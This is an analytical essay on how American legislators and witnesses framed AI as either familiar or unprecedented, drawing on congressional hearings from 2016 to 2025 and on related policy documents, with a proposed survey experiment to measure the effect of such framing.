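Jacobson and colleagues think that the opportunity for cooperation has narrowed since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and bills have become stricter. Legislators may also have come to see AI as ordinary for reasons unrelated to how anyone describes it. On the podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Grossmann asked the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who has studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, whether lawmakers were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" or as a massive risk. Parinandi thought they were treating it as a normal problem, and his explanation was that large companies dominate the discussion and see AI as a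 chance to make money. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, the claim that AI is familiar may reflect how legislators already approach it more than it influences them.

### The experiment that would answer the question

To measure the effect of continuity framing, researchers would need to give legislators or their staff the same facts in different frames, so that differences in their responses couldn't come from one group having learned something the others hadn't. Everyone could read that AI research began in the 1950s, that phones use AI to predict arrival times, and that agents able to work for hours without supervision are recent. One version would introduce these facts by calling agents the latest step in a long-established field, and another by calling them a break with everything the field had produced before. A third would have no introduction, so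 researchers could tell whether the first version lowers concern or the second raises it. The claim that AI is a tool would need a separate test, since it is about who is responsible.

Participants would then rate how likely and how bad certain harms are, for a route finder and for an AI agent separately. They would also say whether they supported a specific bill, such as one requiring outside audits of frontier models, and whether existing agencies could deal with the problem. Half of them should see the bill first, so that thinking about harms doesn't influence everyone's answer. Asking about risk and the bill separately matters because different results would mean different things:

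| Judged risk of agents under continuity framing | Support for the bill | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Reassurance may be reducing support |
| Lower | Unchanged | Legislators feel safer but decide on other grounds |
| Unchanged | Lower | They may think existing rules are enough |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The wording has little effect, or the sample is too small |

Sample size is the main obstacle. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. The effect Lee found on support for a GMO ban was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by its margin of error. Detecting an effect that large would take about 256 people in each group, or 768 across three groups. The contact list Lee used has 7,363 state legislators and 9,432 of their staff, so nearly 5 percent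 of the people on it would have to reply, more than twice the rate Jacobson and colleagues achieved.

If continuity framing had half the effect of Lee's explicit statement about safety, the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it, or about 18 percent of the list. Lee got more data from a limited sample by showing the control group the message afterwards and asking the same questions again. Researchers could do the same, although people who answer a question twice may guess the experiment's purpose.

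## Congressional hearings from 2016 to 2022

Nobody has run an experiment to test how calling AI a familiar technology affects lawmakers' risk judgments, but hearing records show how speakers used this comparison and what they asked Congress to do. At hearings in November 2016, February 2018 and June 2018, speakers played down the robots seen in films, listed familiar products, said general AI was far off, and recommended research funding or restraint in regulation. The order varied, and few speakers made all four points. The forecast about general AI was more reassuring than the list of products.

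These three hearings are a selection from the period. The Joint Economic Committee discussed automation in May 2016, in *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016), before Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI later that year. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on machine learning in December 2017, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019).

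### November 2016: a revolution in daily life

Cruz opened by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, the assembly line, aviation and the internet. He said the country was "on the verge of a new technological revolution", according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office. But he also said that the concept of AI was 60 years old and that AI was "already seeping into our daily lives" through technologies such as search engines, Siri and Alexa.

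These remarks are consistent, because a technology can spread through small conveniences and still transform an economy. Cruz used the familiar products as evidence that the revolution had begun. He then cited a prediction that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and warned that losing the lead to China or Russia could affect national security. His claim about everyday use made AI sound important, and he didn't use it to suggest that AI was safe.

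In his written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Horvitz (2016) said that AI route-planning algorithms had become part of daily life in GPS navigation systems, and cited the 1968 paper on A* in a footnote. Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, also described how the Postal Service had used machine vision since the 1990s to read handwritten addresses. Its machines were sorting more than 25 billion letters a year, apparently without much public notice.

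Horvitz argued that events like a computer beating the world chess champion gave a false impression of sudden jumps, when researchers had made steady improvements. He combined this continuity framing with a discussion of AI's dangers. In the same testimony, he addressed biased data in bail decisions, systems that might manipulate people without their noticing, and fears that a machine could modify its own workings. He asked for public funding for research, including work on law and ethics, and said that formal industry standards might eventually make sense if they didn't impede innovation.

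Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google vice president, also used navigation as an example. Moore (2016) wrote that a smartphone that tells a parent how to get to a child's dental appointment was a simple AI assistant. But he added that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, created the potential to advance from narrow AI to general AI, though he gave no date. He treated the familiar phone assistant and general AI as part of the same field, and did not suggest that the first made the second less likely.

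The witnesses were more reassuring in person. Cruz mentioned SkyNet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right that building AI might be "summoning the demon". The panel agreed there was no imminent threat, according to *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), an account by the Computing Research Association (CRA). Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" at best. All the witnesses also thought people should start working on the dangers now.

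Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, said that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). A range that wide is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a prediction, and its near end was 2026. In both accounts, the witnesses were calm because the machines of 2016 couldn't do very much, and nobody argued that SkyNet was unlikely because Siri was harmless.

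According to CRA, the committee most often heard that the government should invest in basic research. CRA represents computing researchers, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee, so it had reason to notice that theme. But Route Fifty (2016), a publication for state and local officials, also reported Brockman's request for research funding. Sen. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, instead asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?", according to Inverse. His question applies even if general AI is not near, since a narrow system that drives trucks could displace an occupation by itself.

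### February 2018: everyday uses and a "light touch"

Hurd had used Spotify, rather than Hollywood's robots, as his example of AI. Robin Kelly, who spoke next and before any witness, gave different everyday examples. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, she said that banks were using AI to decide who got loans, governments to decide who got public benefits, and courts to decide who went free. She cited a ProPublica investigation into software that some judges used to predict reoffending, which found that the software was twice as likely to label Black people as higher risk when they did not go on to reoffend.

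Whether the claim that AI is already in everyday use reassures anyone depends on which uses the speaker picks. The claim is equally true of Spotify's recommendations and judges' decisions, but a user can skip a bad recommendation, while a defendant can't ignore a judge's decision. Kelly's examples were all of narrow AI, not science fiction, and she found them worrying. She wanted more transparent software and a more diverse workforce to build it.

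The first witness, Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel, returned to gentler examples. He said AI was becoming "a fixture in our daily lives" through speech recognition, recommendations and bank fraud detection. He described research in which AI correctly distinguished two types of heart disease nine times out of ten, while experienced doctors did so three times out of four. He urged lawmakers to use "a light touch", arguing that heavy regulation would put Americans at a disadvantage while other governments invested heavily in AI.

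His case for restraint depended on competition and on AI being new. He said the technology was in its early days, and later in the hearing he warned against imposing rules on "a very young and rapidly moving field", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Yet when he described AI's benefits, he presented it as a fixture. Both descriptions can be true, because a product can be widespread while the technology behind it changes quickly. But the faster the technology changes, the less anyone can infer about the next version from its past record, and the less reassuring everyday use becomes.

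Khosrowshahi was replying to a disagreement about labeling AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, had proposed requiring bots to identify themselves as AI. Khosrowshahi compared this to California's cancer warnings on coffee, which he thought had become so common that they no longer informed anyone. He said the industry was regulating itself, though he allowed that some problems might need legislation.

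Etzioni also said that "AI is a tool" and was not going to take over, as long as people listened to its advice and made their own decisions. A judge who approves whatever the software suggests does not meet that condition, because in practice the judge has handed over the decision. Etzioni liked the phrase "light touch" and opposed laws requiring transparency. He asked members to choose, for themselves or their child, between a transparent diagnostic system that was 80 percent accurate and an opaque one that was 99 percent accurate.

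Etzioni still wanted some new rules. He called AI a tool, and for him that was a reason to regulate what people did with it. He argued that Congress should regulate applications rather than the field of AI, because nobody could say which software counted as AI. He wanted federal rules for self-driving cars and for a talking Barbie that could collect what a child told it.

Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that even hammers and screwdrivers are biased, because they work only in certain ways and circumstances, though people want to believe that these tools and other technology are neutral. When he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, a friend told him that he was breaking the laboratory's face recognition software. The software failed because the researchers had photographed people with much lighter skin than his, so no user could have prevented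 the failure by being careful.

During questions, Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked in an MIT laboratory, asked each witness how long it would be before a machine passed the Turing test, meaning that a person conversing with it couldn't tell it wasn't human. Khosrowshahi said twenty years or more. Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Ian Buck, of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, then answered "decades" when Massie pressed him for a number.

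Etzioni was more careful. He thought true human-level intelligence was at least 20 or 25 years away, but that machines would pass the Turing test much sooner because it mostly tests human gullibility. Massie had called this a speed round, and nobody gave evidence. Kelly then asked how much the government should spend on research each year. After a few seconds of silence, Etzioni suggested "much more than China", but he didn't know exactly how much China was spending.

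### June 2018: a disagreement about general AI

House Science Committee staff planned the third hearing partly around the difference between narrow and general AI, according to their briefing document in the printed record, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018).

Rep. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired the hearing, opened by saying that "one might say AI is already pervasive". She said that narrow AI was behind Siri and Alexa, and that a machine that excelled at poker couldn't parallel park. General AI might bring to mind *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator*, she said, but it was decades away. She called the idea of losing control of machines farfetched, though she acknowledged that scientists were discussing it. She said her constituents cared more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

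Comstock stated her forecast as fact before any witness had testified. Rep. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, then acknowledged that some people had concerns and said everyone in the room likely benefited from AI. His examples were voice assistants, purchase predictions, fraud detection and music recommendations. He concluded that Congress should prioritise AI research so the country didn't fall behind China and Europe. Rep. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was the stuff of dreams and that he strongly feared it could also be the stuff of nightmares, before he too listed everyday examples, including Siri, Alexa and Google Translate.

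Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. His examples of narrow AI included tax preparation software and face recognition. In his oral summary, he told members that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". GAO's written statement attributed this forecast to "some observers", a qualification the oral summary left out. The written statement drew on a forum of 21 experts held almost a year earlier.

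The tax example also shows how much the word "narrow" covers. GAO's statement used a scheme that divides AI into three waves. The first wave included tax programs and other rule-based software, and the second included machine learning systems such as digital assistants and self-driving cars. Systems in the third wave, which had barely begun, would adapt to new situations and explain their decisions. Tax programs and face recognisers are both narrow, but the word describes the range of their tasks, not how dangerous they are. A face recogniser does only one thing, yet its errors can lead police to arrest the wrong person.

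Brockman, testifying again, disagreed about the forecast, saying general AI "might actually be in reach sooner than commonly expected". His main evidence was that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles about every 18 months, so it would have grown only about 12-fold over the same period of a little over five years. If a phone battery that lasted a day had improved as much as AI computing power, he said, it would last 800 years.

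This trend measures the computing that goes into AI systems. Nobody knew how much computing general AI would need, so the trend couldn't be used to predict when general AI would arrive. Brockman admitted this and claimed only that, given such rapid progress, "we can't confidently rule it out".

In his written statement, Brockman also questioned the line between narrow and general AI. He wrote that systems differ in how many tasks they can do and how hard those tasks are, and that researchers had built more general learning systems to solve harder problems. A single technique, the neural network, was now used for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. On a difficult image test, the accuracy of the best systems had risen from about 75 percent in 2011 to 98 percent in 2017, compared with 95 percent for people. If Brockman was right, the translation app on a member's phone was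 an early product of research that might lead to general AI, so the app's existence was no evidence that general AI was far away.

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, similarly treated the age of AI's methods as a reason to expect rapid change. He had worked with neural networks in the 1990s and said that the algorithms weren't very different now, but that the increase in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas, and sooner than many politicians understood.

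Lipinski asked why Brockman and GAO differed. Brockman said he wasn't predicting that general AI would come soon, only that fast-growing computing power had left everyone "in a fog". Persons replied that many experts were "mildly skeptical" because the problems were extremely complex and nobody had really defined human intelligence. Without such a definition, though, it is also hard to say that general AI is decades away. Lipinski was running out of time and cut Persons off to ask about jobs. The forecast received almost no other direct debate.

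The witnesses' views on general AI didn't predict their views on regulation. Persons thought general AI was decades away but said new regulatory approaches were needed, including "sandboxes", where regulators let companies test products under supervision. Brockman thought general AI might be close but saw no need for a new agency. He mainly wanted the government to measure progress in AI, and recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". OpenAI was trying to build general AI, so it stood to gain if people took the prospect seriously, and perhaps if no new agency oversaw the work.

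### What the forecast added

The forecasts at the three hearings concerned several different achievements:

| Speaker | What the forecast was about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2016 | General AI | 10 to 100 years |
| Khosrowshahi, February 2018 | Passing the Turing test | 20 years or more |
| Etzioni, February 2018 | True human-level intelligence | 20 to 25 years or more |
| Comstock, June 2018 | Intelligent behaviour across many tasks | Decades |
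| Persons, June 2018 | Intelligence equal to or beyond a human's | Decades, if ever |
| Brockman, June 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Unknown, possibly soon |

The forecast about general AI and the claim about everyday use can each be true without the other. A member at Comstock's hearing who accepted everything about Siri and fraud detection but thought general AI was five years away would have had little reason to be reassured by the familiar products. A member who had never heard of those products but believed general AI was 50 years away would still have had good reason to put off worrying about it. The product list mainly showed that AI was useful and that the AI of 2018 was narrow, but it couldn't show how long AI would stay narrow.

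Sorting AI into two kinds also made the forecast seem to cover more than it did. A large language model may fall short of human-level intelligence and still do much more harm than a music recommender. A forecast that human-level AI is decades away gives no date for such intermediate systems. Brockman's written statement described a spectrum, which can include them, but Comstock and Persons spoke of two categories.

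The experts had some reason for caution. Horvitz's testimony quoted the 1955 proposal that launched the field. Its founders thought a group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer. Progress over the next 60 years was slower than they expected, so experience probably seemed to support an estimate of "decades." That estimate was still a guess, but members heard it more often as an aside than as a claim someone had to defend.

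### Federal policy and the House of Lords

The same forecast was in official policy before any of these hearings. In October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 recommendations. The report accepted the view that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It also advised regulators to start from existing rules when those already covered a product. The Senate Commerce Committee cited the report in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). Later witnesses who said similar things may have been repeating the report, or may have relied on the same experts as the report did.

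The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, did much of what witnesses had requested. It coordinated federal AI research, supported new research institutes, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. But this overlap doesn't show that testimony persuaded Congress. According to the House Science Committee, Comstock announced in her opening statement in June 2018 that she would introduce a bill that day telling NIST to support AI development, so she had evidently made up her mind before the witnesses spoke. Members of both parties also expressed fear of falling behind China, which could explain the research money even if comparisons to familiar products like Siri had no effect.

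In November 2020 the White House budget office issued guidance telling federal agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation when regulating AI in the private sector, which resembles Intel's request for a light touch. The guidance covered narrow AI but not general AI. That omission does little harm if general AI is decades away but a lot if it isn't, so the forecast mattered here in a way that the everyday-use claim did not. Still, the Trump administration favoured lighter regulation of most industries and would probably have issued similar guidance if nobody had testified about AI.

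In April 2018, the AI committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar position in its report *AI in the UK*. The committee contrasted the robots of popular culture with a more mundane reality, and thought a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage because existing regulators were better placed to act. But it also proposed an ethical code across industries and wanted companies to tell people when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. Like Etzioni, the committee treated AI's presence in ordinary life as a reason for people to know when they were dealing with it.

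By October 2022, the Biden White House was closer to Kelly's view of everyday AI. Its nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* focused on harm from automated systems already in use in areas such as hiring, credit and health care. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, on November 30.

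## Hearings since ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers kept comparing AI with familiar technology, and in 2025 members of both parties cited driving directions as an example of AI. The forecast that general AI was decades away, which had made such examples reassuring in 2018, mostly disappeared. Speakers also used familiar comparisons to argue for regulation, while some who thought AI was wholly new doubted that Congress could regulate it at all.

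### March 2023: ChatGPT as proof of change

On March 8, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Nancy Mace opened a House hearing with sensible remarks, written entirely by ChatGPT, about ethics, transparency and the government's use of AI. She disclosed this after delivering them, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023). Mace used a program that anybody could open in a browser to show that recent advances "have been radical", whereas Hurd had used the software on people's phones five years earlier to show that AI was ordinary.

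Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, told the subcommittee that in 50 years he had never seen anything happen so fast. He called the moment "a clear demarcation: A before and an after", partly for a technical reason. Engineers had built large language models to predict the next word, but the biggest models turned out to have other abilities, and Schmidt said nobody knew exactly what they knew. This is a stronger claim than calling a product new, because if the makers of a system can't say what it can do, they can learn little about its other abilities from a few months of harmless use.

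Several members were alarmed. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, said he had thought he knew something about AI, but what he had heard "has scared the hell out of me". Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, mentioned people who compared AI to television, the computer or the internet. "I think it's beyond that," he said, because people might no longer be able to tell whether a human had made what they were looking at. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, approved of factory robots that tighten bolts, but worried about AI that could replace people at work or imitate a relative's voice in a scam.

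Others were more relaxed. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he wasn't afraid and joked about welcoming "our future overlords". William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, came closest to the everyday-use claim. He said he couldn't imagine life without Google, Apple and Amazon, hadn't been to a grocery store in three years, and expected AI to make him even more efficient.

GPS came up twice, both times in a list of inventions that defence research had produced rather than as an example of AI. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, was arguing for federal investment in AI, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was asking why the government now struggled to adopt new technology.

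Members also compared AI with social media, which they knew well and disliked. Mace said that social media algorithms already fed each political side its own extremes, and that AI might put this "on steroids". Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the comparison was justified. Connolly added that Congress had let social media companies grow almost without regulation, and he didn't expect it to act quickly on AI either. Here a familiar comparison made AI seem more dangerous, much as the Tylenol poisonings made people afraid of other over-the-counter medicines.

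Schmidt did offer some reassurance. He said researchers weren't building the machines of the *Terminator* films, and when Mace interrupted with "Not yet", he replied that they weren't likely to. On jobs, he said he had heard for 20 years that technology would put people out of work, and the country was now short of workers, including the truck drivers whom automation was supposed to replace. He was calling the fear old, rather than the technology. That is a fair reason to distrust predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but Schmidt had just said that AI was unlike anything he had seen, which makes the previous 20 years a weaker guide.

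### November 2023: history as a reason to regulate

Adkins (2023) reported in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* on a November 2023 hearing about learning from history. The chairman, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, began with what sounded like continuity framing: "This is not the first time that humans have developed staggering new innovations." But he then listed the harms that came with the Industrial Revolution, including monopolies, unsafe workplaces, child labour and the weapons of two world wars, and credited trade unions and government regulation with keeping industry in check. He also called AI systems "tools", but said their influence was not neutral because they were biased like the people who made them.

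The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT testified that for the first hundred years of the British Industrial Revolution, working people's real incomes stagnated, their hours increased and their health got worse. He attributed the improvement after 1850 to a change in the direction of technology, which depended on the spread of democracy and new laws to protect workers. It is true, and comforting, that society has survived such changes before, but a worker in 1800 would have died before conditions improved.

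The philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh made the most developed argument from history. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) called it misleading to treat AI as "sui generis", something so unlike anything before it that people aren't equipped to govern it. She said that powerful interests amplified this story because they stood to profit. She agreed that AI was unprecedented in important ways, but wrote that the printing press, the steam engine, the airplane and the automobile were too.

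Her best example was the steamboat, which her doctoral student Bhargavi Ganesh has studied. In the nineteenth century, steam engines sometimes exploded and killed people, and even experts often couldn't predict or explain the explosions. People make a similar complaint about neural networks today. The federal government started regulating steamboats in 1838 without waiting for a full explanation. Its first attempts didn't work well, and it took decades of revision to produce a lasting culture of safety at sea. Vallor concluded that Congress should start early because it would need time to correct its mistakes. She wanted developers to assess their systems' effects on people's rights before release, independent auditors to check high-risk systems, and injured people to have better legal remedies.

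Vallor also told the senators that regulation had made flying safer than driving. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, replied that "regulating transportation devices is completely different". He worried about a machine that might keep learning after its release and perhaps become self-aware. He also doubted that Congress, which he called "this dysfunctional place", would come up with the right answers.

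The exchange shows why risk judgments and support for laws should be treated separately. Johnson took seriously the possibility that AI would destroy humanity. Vallor thought many such warnings were "wildly exaggerated", yet she was the one urging Congress to regulate. Framing AI as new had made Johnson more worried and, apparently, less hopeful that a law would help.

Each of them had a point. Regulators made steamboats and airplanes safer largely by learning from accidents, which were terrible but limited enough that people could write better rules afterward. This approach should also work for biased lending software or an unreliable driverless taxi, but not for a system that people could no longer control, because they might not get a second attempt. Acemoglu agreed with Johnson that AI was harder to regulate than earlier technologies, though he partly blamed people's fascination with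 general intelligence. Vallor accepted that nobody could simply copy the rules for aviation.

### What senators heard from AI companies

Leach studied a different set of hearings, the six on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles of regulation, possible legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of insiders. The 21 witnesses, including the heads of several AI companies, gave about 15 hours of testimony.

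Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked passages that expressed an idea about AI and grouped them into broad themes, taking notes on what shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings. She found three: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to build it to protect the country's interests and values.

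Leach's most striking example of the first theme comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimated that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach points out that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market, and that Russell didn't tell senators what evidence he had used. But Russell was hardly promoting the industry, since he had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

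For the second theme, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Under the third theme, which she calls AI nationalism, the head of a deepfake detection company warned against copying Chinese regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

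Leach writes that industry representatives introduced these ideas and senators then adopted them, but her examples don't always fit that order. Senator Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally, an industry witness, mentioned it at the third. Madry had already told the House in March 2023 that the genie was out of the bottle. The phrase was common, and Booker and Dally could have picked it up anywhere.

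None of the three themes is about familiarity. The second could weaken regulation without making anyone feel safer, because a senator who believes nothing can stop AI has a reason not to try, however frightening it seems. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and he still dismissed a pause. Continuity framing is therefore only one of several ways to argue against strict rules, and it may not have been the main one at these hearings.

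But the study can't show that familiar comparisons were rare. Leach did the coding herself and gives typical examples instead of counts. She also looked especially for ideas about technological progress and for cases where industry defined the public interest. A researcher who searched the same 15 hours for comparisons to phones and calculators might have found some.

Leach writes that ten of the sixteen witnesses represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She labels eight of them as industry (38 percent) and five more as having a past or present tie to it. Counting all thirteen gives 62 percent, almost the same share as ten of sixteen. But the thirteen include Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who signed the letter asking for a pause. Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is too strong if it suggests that they all wanted what the companies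 wanted.

### Innovation amnesia

Presenting a technology as new can also weaken regulation by persuading lawmakers to defer to the companies that understand it. Nathan Schneider calls this problem "innovation amnesia", a term Leach borrows in a footnote. People who treat a technology as entirely new forget what they learned from earlier ones. Schneider thinks they also become too ready to assume that technical progress will bring social progress.

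Leach's own example of something old in AI is its dependence on personal data. She traces the business of collecting and profiting from users' data back to Google in 2001. In 2024, Meta let users keep their data out of its AI model's training only if they lived in the European Union, where an existing privacy law protected them. A legislator can notice that difference, and ask why Americans didn't get the same choice, without knowing anything about neural networks.

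Leach and Vallor both suspect that companies benefit when lawmakers think AI is beyond them. At the March 2023 hearing, Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, said he was probably the least qualified person to question the witnesses, but he still asked reasonable questions about China, cyberattacks and privacy. Schneider worries about members who feel unqualified and leave the subject to the experts instead.

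### June 2025: "AI in the Everyday"

By June 2025 ChatGPT had itself become a familiar example. Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican chairing a House hearing on AI in communications, told members that "whether you know it or not, almost everyone uses AI". His first examples were using ChatGPT to write a shopping list and asking Siri for directions, according to the transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025). Two years earlier, Mace had used ChatGPT to show how radically AI had changed.

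All four opening statements described AI as part of ordinary life, but the speakers wanted different things:

| Member | What was familiar | What the member wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson (Republican, North Carolina) | ChatGPT, Siri's directions, ride-share routes | A light touch, as with the early internet |
| Doris Matsui (Democrat, California) | GPS driving directions, longer battery life | Safeguards, with states free to regulate |
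| Brett Guthrie (Republican, Kentucky) | Spam-call blocking and other uses "over the last couple of decades" | Guardrails only where current law has gaps |
| Frank Pallone (Democrat, New Jersey) | AI entering more parts of everyday life | Strong federal legislation |

Matsui, who cited GPS, wanted more regulation than Hudson did. She said AI was "spreading to all parts of our lives" and gave this as a reason not to block state laws on it. Hudson's list also included a less soothing example, military drones in Ukraine, and he warned that America's adversaries could use AI "to threaten our very way of life". Like Cruz in 2016, he used everyday examples partly to show that AI was important.

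The subject of the hearing also influenced the examples. Much of the AI in telephone networks does narrow work, such as separating a caller's signal from background noise. Jim Shea, whose company makes such software, explained that older systems used one method everywhere, while his could learn the conditions around a particular antenna. It is accurate to call this software a better version of something old, but that isn't evidence about chatbots or agents.

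Even a familiar problem can get worse, however. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, said that Americans received more than 52 billion automated calls in 2024. Criminals had long pretended to be a relative stranded and in need of money, she said, but now they could imitate the relative's voice. Continuity framing fits fraud well, because the crime is old and already illegal. But fraud could still become more common, and old defences, such as trusting a familiar voice, may no longer work.

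Ronnie Vasishta of NVIDIA stressed how new AI was. He told members that it was "not just another app or algorithm" but the engine of a new industrial revolution, and he asked for government support for research. Companies can evidently gain from describing AI as either new or familiar, depending on whether they want government money or fewer rules.

Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, made the everyday-use claim to support regulation. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), he wrote that "AI has long been in our lives" and listed GPS driving directions, bank fraud alerts and spam filters. His next sentence was about biased or ineffective AI in policing, medicine and finance. He gave both pleasant and worrying examples, whereas in 2018 Hurd had given the pleasant ones and Robin Kelly the worrying ones.

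Ramzanali also called AI a normal technology, a phrase he took from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he wished he understood what this meant, and asked how the committee could treat something so complex as normal. Ramzanali replied that he meant the country already had policy tools it could apply, not that AI was weak.

Ramzanali's model was the regulation of railroads. In the nineteenth century, railroads charged farmers more for short shipments than they charged large companies to ship across the country. Farmers began organising in 1867 and persuaded states to ban this. After courts struck down the state laws, Congress passed a national ban in 1887. In 1906 it made railroads sell their coal holdings, which had let a few companies control most of the market for one kind of coal. Ramzanali wanted Congress to learn from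 state laws on AI in the same way.

Chip Pickering, who led a trade association of network, energy and technology companies, also cited historical examples. He said that Congress had helped online commerce grow with a moratorium on internet taxes, which began as a three-year measure and eventually became permanent, and had helped mobile phone companies by overriding some state rules in 1993. He concluded that states should hold off on regulating AI too. Both men compared AI with an older industry, and their advice depended largely on which industry they chose. The railroad comparison fits if companies are already harming people, and the internet comparison fits if rules might stop useful products from being made. Members heard evidence of both that morning, so they couldn't decide what to do from history alone.

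### September 2025: calculators, tractors and superintelligence

Mace's opening statement in September 2025 began with smartphones and weather forecasts. But she then told members that some experts expected general AI within a few years, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Others, she said, thought it was "decades away", if it was possible at all. She said nobody knew which view was right and that Congress should look for solutions "before it is too late". In 2018 Comstock had presented the second view as fact, without mentioning the first.

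Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, made the most traditional version of the everyday-use claim. She testified that she used AI every week to organise her children's school runs and sports schedules. She complained that public debate dwelt on how AI might evolve, when it was already helping millions of Americans. She then asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Her argument was much like Intel's in 2018, although her examples now included a generative AI assistant and autonomous agents.

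Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also said that AI was already here, and she was more sceptical than Mace about general AI. She drew the opposite conclusion to Fabrizio's and wanted rules now, because AI was already affecting people's loans, homes and jobs. She said 38 states had passed more than a hundred measures on AI since January. Ramzanali had described state laws that required transparency, prevented scams and protected renters from unfair pricing by algorithms. We can't tell from the laws how state legislators talked about AI, but these are all everyday uses, and legislators clearly didn't think everyday use exempted a system from new rules. Chaney had made much the same point in Idaho in 2019 when he held up his phone.

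Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, recalled that when he was at school "it was often considered cheating to use a calculator on a test", whereas chief executives now told their employees to use AI several times a day. He asked how schools could prepare students for this without demonising AI. The comparison partly holds, because teachers did learn to live with calculators, but a calculator can't also write the essay. Crane had just asked whether AI would take 30 percent of jobs by 2045 and had recommended the skilled trades to young people, so he wasn't dismissing the risks.

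Burlison used both framings within his five minutes. He began by quoting the British mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines. It would therefore be "the last invention that man may ever need to make". Burlison then compared AI to the tractor. Almost everybody's ancestors were farmers, he said, until machinery let one person do the work of many, and nobody would now go back and take the tractor or harvester away. (The farm workers who sued over California's tomato harvester had at least objected to paying for it with public money.)

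These comparisons lead to different conclusions about work. Burlison used the tractor to argue that AI would multiply what a person could do, so a person would still be needed. Good's machine would be better than people at everything intellectual, including inventing its own replacement, which a tractor cannot do. Farming may be a decent guide to the next few years, but it doesn't help in judging the machine Good described in the passage Burlison had quoted about a minute earlier.

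Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, gave members reason to think past experience would quickly go out of date. He cited research by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a person. That length had been doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI's latest model could manage tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings would take agents past a full working day. Agents now often complete tasks that long. When Mace asked what worried him most, he said losing control of the systems or of their spread.

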